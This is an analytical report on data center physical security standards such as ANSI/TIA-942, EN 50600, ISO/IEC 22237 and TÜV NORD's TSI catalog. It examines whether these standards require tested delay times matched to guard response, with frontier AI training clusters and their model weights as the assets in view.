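# Data center physical security standards and the missing delay ratings

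## What a data center certificate grades and what a delay rating would add

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computers with their power, cooling and network connections. Operators often buy a certificate to show customers or insurers that a site is well run. An auditor compares the site with a published standard and awards a grade. ANSI/TIA-942, a US standard from the Telecommunications Industry Association, has four grades, Rated-1 to Rated-4. The European EN 50600 and the international ISO/IEC 22237 sort a site's spaces into protection classes. Some certificates hardly grade protection against intruders. *Why Data Center Physical Security Is More Critical Than Ever*, an article by TSS Bulletproof, a maker of attack-resistant doors, describes the Uptime Institute's Tier certification as mainly a grade of resilience, redundancy and maintenance.

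A delay rating means that a barrier has been tested to resist a defined set of tools for a stated number of minutes. Manufacturers of doors, fences and cabinets can already have their products tested this way, whether or not data center standards require it.

### The site and what it holds

A frontier training cluster is the set of linked AI processors, usually filling one or more buildings, on which a developer trains a leading model. An intruder would see an industrial site with a fence, a gate, loading docks and halls full of racks, with the transformers, generators and cooling plant that keep the racks running close by. The site's boundary also has openings other than doors. NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023), guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, highlights ducts wide enough for a person, the covers of underground cable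 chambers, and meet-me rooms, which connect different companies' networks and link directly to the racks.

The model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the most portable asset on the site. Whoever copies them can run the model. One trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive. The hardware is bulkier, but thieves can resell it and a patient intruder can tamper with it.

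Continued operation is also worth protecting, and a saboteur may not need to enter a hall to disrupt it. NPSA warns that disruption of the building management system, the computers that control cooling and ventilation, could cause an outage. TSS Bulletproof describes an accidental fire that destroyed one of the cloud company OVHcloud's data centers and took more than 3.6 million websites offline.

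### One break-in, timed

The textbook chapter *Access Delay* explains that an operator usually cannot keep a guard at every asset, so barriers have to slow an intruder until guards or police arrive.

*Detection* is the moment a sensor or a person registers an intrusion. *Assessment* is checking that the alarm is real, for example by looking at a camera image. *Delay* is the time that a barrier or a distance holds up the intruder. *Response time* runs from the alarm until people able to stop the intruder are in position, and it includes assessment and communication. The *time margin* is the delay that remains after detection minus the response time, and it is positive if the responders are in position before that delay runs out.

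*UFC 4-021-02* (2013), the US Department of Defense (DoD) design criteria for electronic security systems, works through a simple break-in. A new text replaced this edition in July 2025. In the example, the intruder climbs a fence in 8 to 10 seconds and crosses 600 feet (about 180 meters) of open ground at 10 feet per second. Breaking through an outer door, window or wall takes one to two minutes, and a hardened inner door takes two to four minutes. The intruder then works for three minutes at the target. Using the midpoint of each range, these times add up to the manual's nominal total of 8 minutes 39 seconds.

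The manual uses response times of five and eleven minutes. The table below gives the time margin for each, assuming the first alarm comes only when the step in question ends.

| Step | Time for the step | Delay left when it ends | Margin, 5-minute response | Margin, 11-minute response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb the fence | 0:09 | 8:30 | +3:30 | −2:30 |
| Cross open ground | 1:00 | 7:30 | +2:30 | −3:30 |
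| Breach the outer door | 1:30 | 6:00 | +1:00 | −5:00 |
| Breach the inner door | 3:00 | 3:00 | −2:00 | −8:00 |
| Work at the target | 3:00 | 0:00 | −5:00 | −11:00 |

With the five-minute response, if a sensor on the fence raises the alarm, responders arrive three and a half minutes before the intruder finishes. If the first alarm comes when the inner door gives way, 5 minutes 39 seconds into the intrusion, they arrive two minutes after the intruder has finished. The fence, doors and guards are the same in both cases, and only the sensor's position differs. With the eleven-minute response, even an alarm at the fence comes too late, because the intruder can complete the whole path before responders arrive. That site needs stronger barriers or closer responders, and more cameras will not help.

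Only delay after the first detection helps responders, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) technical guidance for nuclear sites. DoD's *Electronic Security Systems* (2025), the current edition of the US criteria, likewise starts the timeline when a sensor or an observer detects the adversary. Barriers that come before detection may still deter people, but the IAEA cautions that deterrence is difficult to measure and that the absence of attacks on a site does not prove that the site deters them.

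The IAEA treats assessment as the last part of detection, and *UFC 4-021-02* also counts it as part of detection, whereas the definition of response time above starts at the alarm and so includes assessment. Either convention works as long as the assessment time is counted exactly once, but it is easily left out. Suppose a site quotes a five-minute response time measured from the dispatch of the guards, and its control room takes 90 seconds to confirm the alarm. Measured from the alarm, the response takes six and a half minutes. If an alarm at the outer door seemed to leave the responders a minute to spare, they would arrive 30 seconds late.

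The times in the DoD example are illustrative estimates, and real times vary between attempts. A fuller calculation therefore gives a probability of interruption, the chance that responders reach the intruder before the task is complete.

What counts as "finished" depends on the asset. *UFC 4-021-02* distinguishes a containment strategy, in which the intruder may reach the asset but responders arrive soon afterwards, from denial, which stops the intruder before any physical access. Containment may be enough against a thief who must still load heavy processors into a van, but it does little against someone who needs only a moment to wreck a cooling pump. DoD warns that denial can be very expensive because it requires early detection, long delay and a fast response.

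The scheme also suits forcible attacks, in which the intruder accepts being noticed, better than surreptitious ones. For surreptitious attacks, NPSA recommends basing security on detection rather than delay.

### How a barrier earns its minutes

The inner door in the example holds for "two to four minutes", but a designer who wants a firmer figure can use a timed test. BRE Global's *LPS 1175* (2020) is a British standard for the intruder resistance of doors, walls, fences, cabinets and similar products. Each rating combines a letter from A to H, which indicates the tool kit and number of attackers, with a delay of 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes. A door rated C5 has resisted one attacker with kit C for five minutes. The 2020 text is Issue 8.1, but Secured by Design, a British police crime-prevention scheme, names Issue 8.2 in *General Security* as the latest revision it accepts, so a buyer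 should check the tool lists against the newer text.

The kits climb steeply:

- **Kit A** holds easily concealed tools such as a knife, pliers and a short lever, with a limit of 2.5 kg.
- **Kit C** adds among other things a small axe, a crowbar, a gas torch and a 12-volt drill, up to 10 kg.
- **Kit E** brings in a sledgehammer and an 18-volt grinder, up to 25 kg.
- **Kit F** has 36-volt tools, and from here on two people attack together, each with up to 25 kg.
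- **Kit H** includes an oxyacetylene cutter and a petrol-driven concrete chainsaw.

For the test, the manufacturer supplies drawings and a specimen, which is installed by the weakest method that the installation instructions allow. A team leader directs and times the work while one or two operatives attack. They may make exploratory attempts first, and they choose the methods they expect to work fastest. A door fails if, within the rated minutes, they can push an elliptical block of 400 by 225 millimeters, representing a human body, through it. Richard Hilson, sales director of an access-control company, says that 95% of products fail at the first attempt (Hilson, in *Security Perimeters*), though he gives no source for the figure.

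The rated minutes are easy to misread, mainly because they count only the time a tool is acting on the product. The clock stops when the testers rest or change tools, and when their leader calls an inspection. BRE Global allows a test for a five-minute rating to last up to 20 minutes, and a test for a 20-minute rating up to an hour. A designer should not count on that extra time, because real attackers can take turns and bring a second grinder with a fresh disc already fitted. The rated minutes are best treated as a minimum against the same number of attackers with the same tools, and they can't be used to estimate the delay against a larger tool kit.

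LPS 1175 does not cover explosives, firearms, vehicle impact or chemical attack. Tools also improve, and Hilson notes that each kit reflects what criminals could obtain when BRE Global last revised the list. Professional-grade cordless cutting tools, he adds, now cost under £200. By his account, LPS 1175 has kept up better than EN 1627, a European classification for burglar resistance, in which the power tools for the two highest classes he discusses still run on mains electricity. Hilson works in the trade, but anyone can check this point against the published tool lists.

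Several other limits matter at a data center:

- **Fences.** The rating covers cutting or breaking through. Climbing over and tunnelling under are out of scope, so a fence rated at ten minutes may still cost a good climber only seconds. BRE Global does require greater height and a topping on fences rated at ten minutes or more.
- **Locks.** The best rating applies to a fully locked door. An electric lock that releases when the power fails leaves the door merely latched, and BRE Global credits a latched door with no intruder resistance.
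- **Walls.** The test assumes that the surrounding wall is at least as strong as the product. A rated door in a plasterboard partition protects very little.

Designers can stack layers. BRE Global expects most buyers to reach ten minutes against kit F with two F5 products in a row, since a single F10 product is harder to achieve. But the two layers give responders the full ten minutes only if the alarm comes before the attack on the outer layer begins. In Hilson's example, a barrier offers ten minutes, nobody notices the attack until minute eight, and the response takes fifteen minutes. If nothing else delays the attackers, the responders arrive thirteen minutes too late, even though the barrier's certificate is accurate.

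### Three ways to write a requirement

A standard can ask for protection in terms of a feature, the performance of a component, or the performance of the whole system.

| Form | Example | What an auditor must see | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | "The entrance has an interlocked door" (two doors, of which only one opens at a time) | The door | How long it holds |
| Component performance | "The door resists these tools for five minutes" | A test certificate, and an installation that matches it | Whether anyone comes within the five minutes |
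| System performance | "Responders arrive before the task is done" | Alarm tests, barrier times along each path and timed response drills | Attacks stronger than those assumed |

An auditor can check a feature requirement in a minute, two auditors will usually agree on the result, and the operator controls everything the requirement mentions. A system requirement is much harder to verify, and meeting it may depend on a police force that has signed no agreement. But nobody can compute a time margin from a list of features. Two sites can both have the required fence, cameras, interlocked door and guards while one has a margin of plus three minutes and the other has a margin of minus eight.

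A clause that includes a number is not always a performance requirement. "Camera recordings kept for 90 days" and "walls of 200 mm concrete" both describe features, even though the wall will cause delay. A clause that cites a timed test standard is a component requirement even if it states no times itself. "Guards reach any alarm within ten minutes" is also a component requirement, because it covers only the response. A clause belongs in the system row only if it ties the delay remaining after detection to the response time.

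Guidance in other fields does cover the security system as a whole. The governing principle of *UFC 4-021-02* is that the time between detection and response should be shorter than the time an intruder needs to damage or compromise the asset. For nuclear sites, the IAEA lets a state define the required protection through performance objectives, prescriptive requirements or a mixture. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025) calls for evaluating both the individual components and the whole system, and its annexes include sample test plans for fence delay and response time.

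The claim to be tested is that data center standards mostly use the feature form, some use the component form, and few or none require the system form. TSS Bulletproof, a door maker, summarizes ISO 27001, an information security standard, as containing a list of fourteen physical controls. This weakly supports the claim, but only the wording of the clauses can show what the standard requires. A single clause in a current data center standard requiring the operator to show that responders arrive within the delay left after detection would refute "none". A handful of such clauses in standards that operators use would also cast doubt on "few".

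## Reading an ANSI/TIA-942 rating for physical security

The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA) develops and maintains ANSI/TIA-942 through TR-42, its engineering committee for telecommunications cabling. Besides cabling, the standard now covers site location, the building, power, cooling, fire safety and physical security, according to TIA's *Providing Assurance of Resilience, Security, Quality*.

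The four levels started as advice. A 2003 tutorial in the files of IEEE, the electrical engineers' association, lists "infrastructure tiering" among the planned informative annexes. Informative annexes in TIA standards only describe, while normative ones are binding, as Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Revised TIA-942 Data Center Standard Approved for Publication* explains. The first edition, TIA's *Telecommunications Infrastructure Standard for Data Centers* (2005), called the levels Tier 1 to Tier 4. According to Siemon, a cabling manufacturer, people misused the informative annex to "certify" sites, and revision A removed the tier wording. Revision B followed in 2017 and revision C in May 2024.

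### What the four levels measure

TIA defines each level by how a site's power, cooling and network connections are arranged, and adds a sentence about "physical events". A distribution path is the route a service such as power takes to the computers.

| Level | Components and distribution paths | Protection against physical events |
|---|---|---|
| Rated-1, basic | No spare components, one path | "Limited" |
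| Rated-2, redundant components | Spare components, one path | "Improved" |
| Rated-3, concurrently maintainable | Spare components, several paths; staff can service any part without shutting down the computers | Against "most" events |
| Rated-4, fault tolerant | Spare components, several active paths; one fault anywhere causes no downtime | Against "almost all" events |

An engineer can test the middle column at a Rated-3 site by switching off a pump and checking whether the computers keep running. The right-hand column has no comparable test, because "most physical events" has no meaning until someone lists the events. In the 2005 edition, the phrase covers intentional and accidental events, natural or man-made, so burglaries and floods both count. A site could therefore meet the description mainly through good drainage and a strong roof.

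Designers treat the levels as availability targets. *Planificación y diseño de un CPD de respaldo* (Pérez Martín, 2014), a Spanish engineering thesis, designs a backup data center to Tier 4 and describes the standard as a set of design rules that depend on the availability the owner wants. Its section on security systems covers intrusion detection, alarms, cameras and access control, which help a site detect or admit people but don't indicate how long a door would withstand an attack.

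The Uptime Institute's Tier system, which also has four levels, is older, introduced in 1995 according to Schneider Electric's *Guidelines for Specifying Data Center Criticality / Tier Levels*. EPI, which audits sites against the TIA standard, describes the two systems' outcomes as similar in *ANSI/TIA-942 Conformity Certification* and pairs Rated-3 with Uptime's Tier III. They are similar in power and cooling, but Uptime's topology Tiers do not grade resistance to intruders, so a contract that accepts "Tier III or Rated-3" lets a site qualify without meeting any security requirements.

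### The security rows

TIA sells the standard, and one reseller lists the superseded revision B at €521. The rows below come from the 2005 edition. Later revisions have changed the tables, so these values need to be checked against revision C before they are used in a contract.

The Security Industry Association (2025), a trade body, reports that builders often copy physical security measures from outdated specifications or drop them in the last round of cost cutting. It also reports that many data centers spend 5% or less of their construction budget on physical protection.

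| Row (2005 edition) | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Form of requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors into computer rooms | Industrial-grade lock | Intrusion detection | Card or biometric access, both in and out | As Tier 3 | Feature |
| Generators | Industrial-grade lock | Intrusion detection | Intrusion detection | Intrusion detection | Feature |
| Accessible outside windows | Off-site monitoring | Intrusion detection | Intrusion detection | Intrusion detection | Feature |
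| Cameras on perimeter and parking | None | None | Yes | Yes | Feature |
| Camera recording | None | None | Digital, 20 frames a second | As Tier 3 | Feature |
| Guards per shift | None | 1 per 3,000 m², at least 2 | 1 per 2,000 m², at least 3 | As Tier 3 | Feature |
| Bullet resistance, lobby security counter | None | None | Level 3 | Level 3 | Component performance |
| Battery backup for security field devices | None | 4 hours | 8 hours | 24 hours | Component performance |
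| Fire rating of computer room doors | Building code | Building code | At least ¾ hour | At least 1½ hours | Component performance |

**Access control and monitoring.** The 2005 table lists a lock, a sensor or a card reader for each door or opening, room by room. "Intrusion detection" on a computer room door doesn't specify when the sensor must trip. A simple contact switch that trips when the door opens would satisfy the row, and so would a vibration sensor that trips at the first blow. In the DoD example, the alarm came when the inner door gave way, and responders who needed five minutes arrived two minutes late. A vibration sensor would give them the full time it takes to break through the door.

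The trade magazine Electrical Contractor lists mantraps at all entrances to the computer room as a recommendation for Tier 3. A mantrap is a small lobby with interlocked doors that keep a second person from slipping in on the first person's credential. The recommendation doesn't cover the mantrap's glass, frame or lock, which determine how long it would withstand a sledgehammer.

The 2005 edition specifies some doors and walls by material. Tier 2 security doors should be solid wood in metal frames, as Electrical Contractor also reports. The walls of security equipment and monitoring rooms should be lined with plywood at least 16 mm thick, glued and screwed every 300 mm. The plywood lining is the closest the edition comes to requiring a barrier against forced entry, but it is still a feature requirement because the edition gives no figure for how long the plywood would withstand an attack.

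The staffing row is less of a response requirement than it looks. For a training building of 40,000 m², the Tier 3 ratio gives 20 guards per shift, but it doesn't specify where they stand, whether they may confront an intruder or how soon they must reach a given door. Five guards inside the building might well respond sooner than 20 in a gatehouse 600 meters from the hall. A guard running from the gatehouse at 3 meters per second would need 3 minutes 20 seconds just to cover the distance, not counting the time to assess the alarm or open doors on the way.

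Live camera video shortens alarm assessment if somebody is watching the right screen when the alarm sounds. The recording rate of 20 frames a second does not affect assessment time, although recordings help investigators afterwards.

The backup battery row does set a performance value, which an engineer can test by disconnecting the supply and checking whether the card readers and sensors still work after 24 hours. The battery's runtime also affects delay if the same battery powers electric locks that release when they lose power.

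The bullet and fire rows show that the table's format can carry tested ratings. The bullet row gives only "Level 3". If that refers to UL 752, the usual American ballistic test, the counter has to stop three shots from a .44 Magnum handgun. The fire row gives its value as a time, and a Tier 4 computer room door needs a rating of at least 90 minutes. The 2005 table has no figure for how long the same door must resist a crowbar. The fire rating can't substitute for that figure, because a furnace test measures how the door withstands heat, not prying.

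No row in the 2005 table gives a forced-entry time, a set of attack tools or a response time. The table mentions delay only once, for emergency exits at Tiers 3 and 4, where it calls for delayed egress "per code". A delayed-egress lock sounds an alarm and holds an exit shut for a short time, commonly 15 seconds, after someone pushes the bar from inside. This may slow a thief carrying processors out, but fire codes keep the period short so that people can escape. The lock also does not give the door a rating against attack from outside.

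In the table, Tier 4 also adds little protection against intruders beyond Tier 3. Moving up to Tier 4 requires expensive power and cooling equipment, but the rows for guards, cameras and computer room doors stay the same. The security gains are mostly longer battery life, card access at the fiber vaults and a second bullet-resistant counter, in shipping and receiving. On the 2005 values, a Tier 4 site is not necessarily harder to break into than a Tier 3 site.

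### What revision C changed

TIA names physical security among the areas that revision C affects, but public accounts give few details of the changes. Jacques Fluet, director of TIA's data center program, writes that the revision clarifies details of security and remote operation to bring them closer to industry practice (Fluet, in *TIA-942 Data Center Infrastructure Standard Keeps Pace with the Evolving Digital World*). He also calls the requirements clearer and "outcome-driven", which would help anyone looking for performance values.

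ISE Magazine's *TIA-942-C Data Center Standard Brings a Host of Changes and Updates* gives a more detailed account, which does not support that for security. It summarizes a webinar by three main contributors to the revision, including its editor, Jonathan Jew. Jew reported that the committee had replaced "Yes/No" in the rating tables with "Required/Not Required" and clarified access control and monitoring. Another contributor pointed out that the new wording makes audits easier because an operator can see what it takes to pass. But a cell marked "Required" still describes only a feature, unless the row names a tested rating or a time.

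The committee also made fire resistance the same for all walls, ceilings and roofs. A forced-entry rating would likewise need to be the same for every surface of a room, since an intruder will pick the weakest one.

Revision C also allows for "lights-out" data centers, which run without staff in the building. Even with excellent sensors, such a site can depend entirely on responders from elsewhere, so its barriers need to hold until they arrive. Readers would need to check the purchased text to see whether revision C sets stricter barrier requirements for unstaffed sites.

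*TIA-942 Revision C of Data Center Infrastructure Standard*, a list of the main changes by the standards seller Accuris, shows that the committee also changed two annexes from informative to normative: the one on ratings and the one on site selection and building design. However, an owner may use any data center rating system, and the TIA tables bind only an owner who uses TIA's own ratings. A contract that asks only for "conformity with ANSI/TIA-942-C" may therefore leave out the security rows. The buyer has to name the rating system and the level, for example "Rated-3 under the rating tables of ANSI/TIA-942-C".

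None of these accounts mentions a forced-entry time, a tool set or a response time in revision C. They are summaries and could easily have omitted a single row, so this is weaker evidence than the 2005 table itself. A reader with a copy of revision C could settle the question in perhaps an hour by looking for units of time in the security rows and for references to intruder-resistance tests such as LPS 1175.

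### The addendum on artificial intelligence

TIA is now writing a supplement for AI computing, known as TIA-942-C-1. On February 26, 2026, it invited participants and listed cabling designers, installers, consultants, architects, manufacturers, system owners, facilities managers and contractors as possible stakeholders. It didn't list security specialists, guard forces or police, though the list is open-ended.

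The March 24 announcement lists high-density, high-speed cabling, cooling (including liquid cooling) and electrical systems as the addendum's planned content, and does not mention physical security (TIA, 2026). TIA aims to publish the addendum in mid-2027. According to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *TIA Will Publish AI-Focused Addendum to 942 Data Center Standard*, TR-42.1, the subcommittee in charge, was due to review a first draft in June 2026. The text is not final, and the subcommittee could still widen its scope. Under the announced plan, however, a frontier training cluster would get new rules for cabling, cooling and electrical systems but keep the security rows written for data centers in general.

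### What an auditor certifies

TIA does not audit sites itself. It licenses certification bodies after checking their competence, impartiality and consistency, and their auditors work to three types of certificate:

- **Design.** The auditor reviews the design documents. The certificate lasts one year, and the owner can extend it if the site is not yet operating.
- **Facilities.** The auditor inspects the built site as well as the documents. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit by the end of the first year and another by the end of the second.
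- **Ready.** This covers the design of a modular data center and needs renewal every year.

By TIA's count, over 800 data centers in more than 60 countries hold certificates. When TIA-942 got its own website, the trade magazine Mission Critical reported that other sites had claimed compliance on their own word or after an audit by someone without the right credentials. A buyer should therefore look the site up in TIA's public registry.

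An entry in TIA's registry gives little information about security. *Dataplanet N.V., Blue Nap Americas Data Center*, the entry for a site in Curaçao, shows a certificate for the constructed facility with a single rating of 4 and no separate grade for security. It lists the certificate under revision C, but the award date, March 22, 2024, is about two months before TIA published that revision. There may be a simple explanation, such as a later update, but a buyer would want to know which edition's security rows the auditor applied. Another entry, for a Princeton Digital Group site near Jakarta, has a title that limits the certificate to named computer rooms, so anyone relying on it would have to check whether their equipment is in one of those rooms. That certificate is under revision B and runs until March 2027.

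The full audit report contains more than the registry does. EPI explains that auditors grade architecture, electrical systems, mechanical systems and telecommunications separately and then give an overall rating. Physical security falls under architecture, together with fire safety and site location, so even the architecture grade doesn't measure physical security alone. La Salle-URL's *TIA 942 Standard and the Tier* also puts access control and cameras in the architecture group.

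Under the 2005 edition, a site's overall level equals the lowest of its four discipline ratings, so a site at Tier 4 in everything except electrical systems, where it reaches only Tier 2, is a Tier 2 site. Uptime applies much the same rule to the subsystems that affect a site's operation. Jain (2005), in *TIA-942 Datacenter Standardization*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, complained that a site could have Tier 4 telecommunications and still be a Tier 1 data center. Jain also objected that the standard mentioned staffing, testing and procedures without really discussing them, and response to an intrusion depends on all three.

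Under a lowest-grade rule, a site that misses a security requirement can't make up for it with more generators, but a site that exceeds the requirement gets no credit for doing so. Two Rated-3 sites may have the same card readers on their computer room doors, and their certificates will look identical even if one door resists forced entry for ten minutes longer than the other. This is true however many criteria the certification covers. The operator of a Rated-3 data center in Houston told Mission Critical that its certification covered more than 2,600, including security criteria.

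To verify a delay time, an auditor would have to add several steps to the present routine. During the design review, the auditor could look for the door's test certificate, compare the tool kit and the time it lists with the requirement, and check on the drawings that the surrounding wall is at least as strong. On site, the auditor would compare the installed door, lock and fixings with the tested specimen and find out whether staff keep the door fully locked. The auditor would not need to attack the door, because that would ruin it and repeat the laboratory's test.

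Testing the response requires a live exercise. The auditor would trigger the sensor and time how long people able to deal with an intruder take to get into position. A site can fail this exercise even if every door meets its rating. A Design certificate could never cover the response, because the guards may not have been hired when the auditor reads the drawings. The Facilities inspection could include the exercise, and the two surveillance audits would be good times to repeat it if the operator has changed its guard contractor or rearranged its patrols.

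## Reading EN 50600, ISO/IEC 22237 and TSI.STANDARD for resistance times

The 2005 TIA table contains no forced-entry time. The European documents come closer to a delay rating. One of them lists times in minutes for fences, and one of its clauses bases the guards' permitted reaction time on the site's other protection.

EN 50600 is a series of data center standards from CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization, and ISO/IEC 22237 is its international counterpart. Every part of both series has the main title *Information technology*, so a buyer has to identify each part by its number. EN 50600-2-5, CENELEC's *Information technology* (2021), and ISO/IEC 22237-6, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), cover security systems, and their tables of contents match almost clause for clause. TSI.STANDARD is a catalog of audit criteria from TÜV NORD CERT, a German certification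 company. Version 4.6, TÜV NORD's *Trusted Site Infrastructure* (2024), is the basis for the company's own certificate and, with some added criteria, for certificates under EN 50600 and ISO/IEC 22237.

### From a risk analysis to a protection class

Under EN 50600-2-5, the organization responsible for the site's assets begins with a risk analysis that covers the value of the assets, the likelihood of an attack, whether the threat is forcible or surreptitious, and the site's vulnerabilities. After choosing a first set of countermeasures, the owner either accepts each remaining risk, adds measures to reduce it, transfers it to another party such as an insurer, or stops the activity that causes it. CENELEC sets minimum requirements for the various spaces, but two owners of identical processors can end up with different protection above that minimum because they accept different risks.

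The owner then assigns each space a protection class from 1 to 4 for each of five hazards: unauthorized access, intrusion, fire that starts inside, other environmental events inside, and environmental events outside. In CENELEC's example, a generator in a detached structure needs no fire compartment but needs protection against unauthorized access and intrusion. The previous edition, CENELEC's *Information technology* (2016), required a space to meet its class for every hazard, so a single class number for a room covered all of them, which it no longer does.

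CENELEC also writes that "there is no concept of a data centre of a given Protection Class". An operator who advertises a "class 4 data center" is therefore using a grade that doesn't exist in the standard. A buyer should ask which rooms are in class 4 and for which hazard.

### One server hall behind four boundaries

If a fenced building contains a hall of AI processors, and the owner's risk analysis puts that hall in class 4 against unauthorized access, CENELEC's "Onion Skin" (or "Defence in Depth") model gives the site four boundaries.

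| Class | Boundary at this site | Who may be inside it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Site fence | The public, or some of the public |
| 2 | Outer walls and entrances of the building | Any authorized person, including visitors |
| 3 | Wall and door between the building's entrance and the data center area | Specified employees and tenants; others need an escort |
| 4 | Wall and door of the hall | Specified employees and tenants with an identified need; others need an escort |

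If the site has no fence, the outer walls of the building become the boundary of class 1, and the boundaries of classes 2, 3 and 4 all lie inside. The intruder still crosses four boundaries but has no open ground to cross after the first. In the DoD example, crossing that ground took the intruder a minute, so two class 4 halls can differ by a minute of delay even if their doors and walls are identical.

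All parts of a boundary must have the same level of resistance to unauthorized access. A strong door in a plasterboard partition would break this rule. But the rule only requires the parts to be equal, so a uniformly weak boundary would also satisfy it. CENELEC also applies the classes vertically, so they cover lift shafts, stairwells and the risers that carry cables between floors.

Pipes and cables that cross from one class to another need only the protection suited to the lower class, but the operator must design their routes so that people can't pass through without authorization. CENELEC adds that national or local regulations can prevent an operator from securing maintenance holes outside the premises. NPSA warns about openings like these, and an assessor should follow each duct on the drawings from the street to the hall.

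### Unauthorized access and intrusion

The 2021 edition of EN 50600-2-5 put intrusion in a separate clause, and ISO/IEC did the same in 2024. The clause on unauthorized access covers who may enter a space and how the site checks them. The intrusion clause has its own detection levels and its own requirements for each protection class.

For access control, CENELEC describes four levels:

- **Low:** a mechanical key and a manual log.
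- **Medium:** an electronic card or token, with an electronic log.
- **High:** a card or token together with a PIN or a biometric check.
- **Very high:** everything in the level below, plus a way to stop unregistered entry and "piggy-backing", in which a second person follows the first one in.

The designer has to specify a suitable solution for crossing each class boundary. Moving up these levels makes it harder to enter with a stolen or borrowed card, but adds no delay against someone breaking in with a crowbar.

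The public preview of EN 50600-2-5 ends at clause 6.2.3, on roofs, so it omits the access requirements for each class in clause 6.3 and the detection requirements in clause 7. A buyer with the full text should check which detection level each class needs, and above all whether the sensors must react when an attack on a wall or door begins or only once somebody is inside.

The contents lists of EN 50600-2-5 and ISO/IEC 22237-6 have headings for security lighting, video surveillance, intruder alarms, access control, and event and alarm monitoring. Neither has a heading for guards, police or response times. This is weak evidence that the standards don't cover response, since a sentence about it could appear under alarm monitoring, or in EN 50600-3-1, which covers running the site.

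### Where EN 1627 comes in

EN 1627 classifies the burglar resistance of doors, windows, curtain walls, grilles and shutters. In higher resistance classes (RC), the testers use more capable tools and the product has to hold for longer. A clause that specifies an RC is therefore a component requirement.

CENELEC's 2016 edition listed EN 1627 among its normative references, the documents a site must follow to conform. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2018), the forerunner of the current international text, also listed it. Both series therefore relied in some form on tested burglar resistance, so calling them pure feature checklists was never quite accurate.

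EN 1627 is missing from the references in the 2021 edition of EN 50600-2-5, but CENELEC probably moved the requirement instead of abolishing it. The scope of the 2016 edition included "constructional" solutions against unauthorized access, whereas the 2021 edition leaves construction to EN 50600-2-1, the part on buildings. CENELEC's *SIST EN 50600-2-1:2021* (2021) has "Protection Class Boundaries" in the headings of two clauses, 7.6 for the perimeter and 8.4 for the building. The international part on buildings, ISO/IEC 22237-2, includes "physical intrusion protection" in its scope, according to the abstract of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024). Anyone buying these standards to look for resistance times would do better to start with the parts on buildings than with those on security systems.

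The TÜV NORD catalog is a good public clue to what those clauses contain, because TÜV NORD marks the criteria it added for full compliance with EN 50600 or ISO/IEC 22237. One marked criterion requires RC2 for the walls, doors, windows and grilles of areas in protection classes 3 and 4. For classes 1 and 2, the resistance depends on the risk analysis, and the operator has to explain the choice in the site's security concept.

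Another marked criterion applies where a fence forms the boundary of a protection class, and this one does give minutes:

| Quality of the boundary | Minimum fence height | Resistance time |
|---|---|---|
| RC2 | 2.0 m | 2 minutes |
| RC3 | 2.4 m | 5 minutes |
| RC4 | 2.8 m | 10 minutes |

The heights include an extension that makes the fence hard to climb, and taller objects that could help a climber must be at least 2 meters away. So at least one document regularly used to certify data centers contains resistance times, though they are weaker than a delay rating. The fence's design has to take the times into account, but the criterion doesn't require a test certificate, and the title of EN 1627 doesn't mention fences. The criterion also shows how TÜV NORD applies the two series, but doesn't prove their wording.

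For doors and windows, trade literature usually gives resistance times of three minutes for RC2, five for RC3 and ten for RC4. The fence criterion is two minutes, so a specification that says only "RC2" could be read as requiring either two or three minutes.

Protection classes 3 and 4 both require RC2, so moving a hall from class 3 to class 4 doesn't make its own door stronger. It adds a second RC2 boundary, because TÜV NORD requires a class 3 area to surround every class 4 area completely. At three minutes each, the two boundaries give the example hall about six minutes of tested resistance behind its fence and outer wall. The fence and outer wall may add more, depending on the owner's risk analysis.

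### TSI.STANDARD's four levels

TÜV NORD describes its levels by protection and availability, from "average" at Level 1 to "very high" protection and "maximum" availability at Level 4. The phrase "increased intrusion resistance" first appears in the description of Level 3.

| Subject | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borders between the IT zone and public areas | RC2 | RC2 | RC3, or two RC2 borders with intrusion monitoring | As Level 3 |
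| Borders between technical rooms and public areas | No requirement | "Intrusion resistant", no class given | As Level 2 | RC2 |
| Alarm system | Grade 2, alerts at least an on-call service | Grade 3, alerts a permanently staffed station | As Level 2 | As Level 2 |
| Monitoring of the security zone's borders | No separate requirement | No separate requirement | Must be able to detect a crossing | Adds a monitored line outdoors, such as the fence |
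| Entry to the IT area | Access control system | As Level 1 | Adds a PIN or biometric check, and admits one person at a time | As Level 3, with equipment that enforces single entry |
| Guards | No requirement | No requirement | Close to the site | On the premises |

Level 3 therefore raises the requirement from RC2 to RC3, or from one RC2 border to two. The requirement covers walls, ceilings, doors, windows and ducts, so TÜV NORD applies the resistance classes to more parts of a building than the title of EN 1627 lists.

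TSI Level 4 keeps the Level 3 requirements for the border of the IT zone. The top level in the 2005 TIA table likewise adds little protection against intruders, but TSI Level 4 improves the time margin more, because a monitored fence can trigger the alarm earlier and on-site guards have less distance to cover. Level 4 also bans windows in IT rooms and requires a vehicle barrier along the edge of the property.

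The row on technical rooms matters most for sabotage, because those rooms hold the power and cooling equipment. Their borders with public areas need a stated resistance class only at Level 4. But if a Level 3 site also has TÜV NORD's EN 50600 or ISO/IEC 22237 certificate, the added criteria put its mechanical rooms, electrical distribution and fuel supply in at least protection class 3, which means RC2. The additional certificate may therefore be more useful than it seems to a buyer worried about sabotage.

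At Levels 3 and 4, assessors expect a test certificate, a certificate from the installer, or both for the burglar-resistant parts of the IT zone's border. An installer's certificate on its own is weaker evidence, because it may confirm only that the part was installed properly, not that anyone tested a specimen by attacking it. The criterion for Levels 1 and 2 doesn't mention certificates.

From Level 2 upward, assessors also read a detailed operating manual that includes a hazard analysis covering criminal acts. For the EN 50600 and ISO/IEC 22237 certificates, the operator must plausibly derive the security requirements from a business risk analysis and document the intrusion resistance chosen for each protected zone. At Levels 3 and 4, the operator must also supply proof of the performance and function tests done on the security systems at commissioning. Such tests can show that a sensor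 triggers an alarm, but the catalog's security, organization and documentation criteria don't require a timed guard drill.

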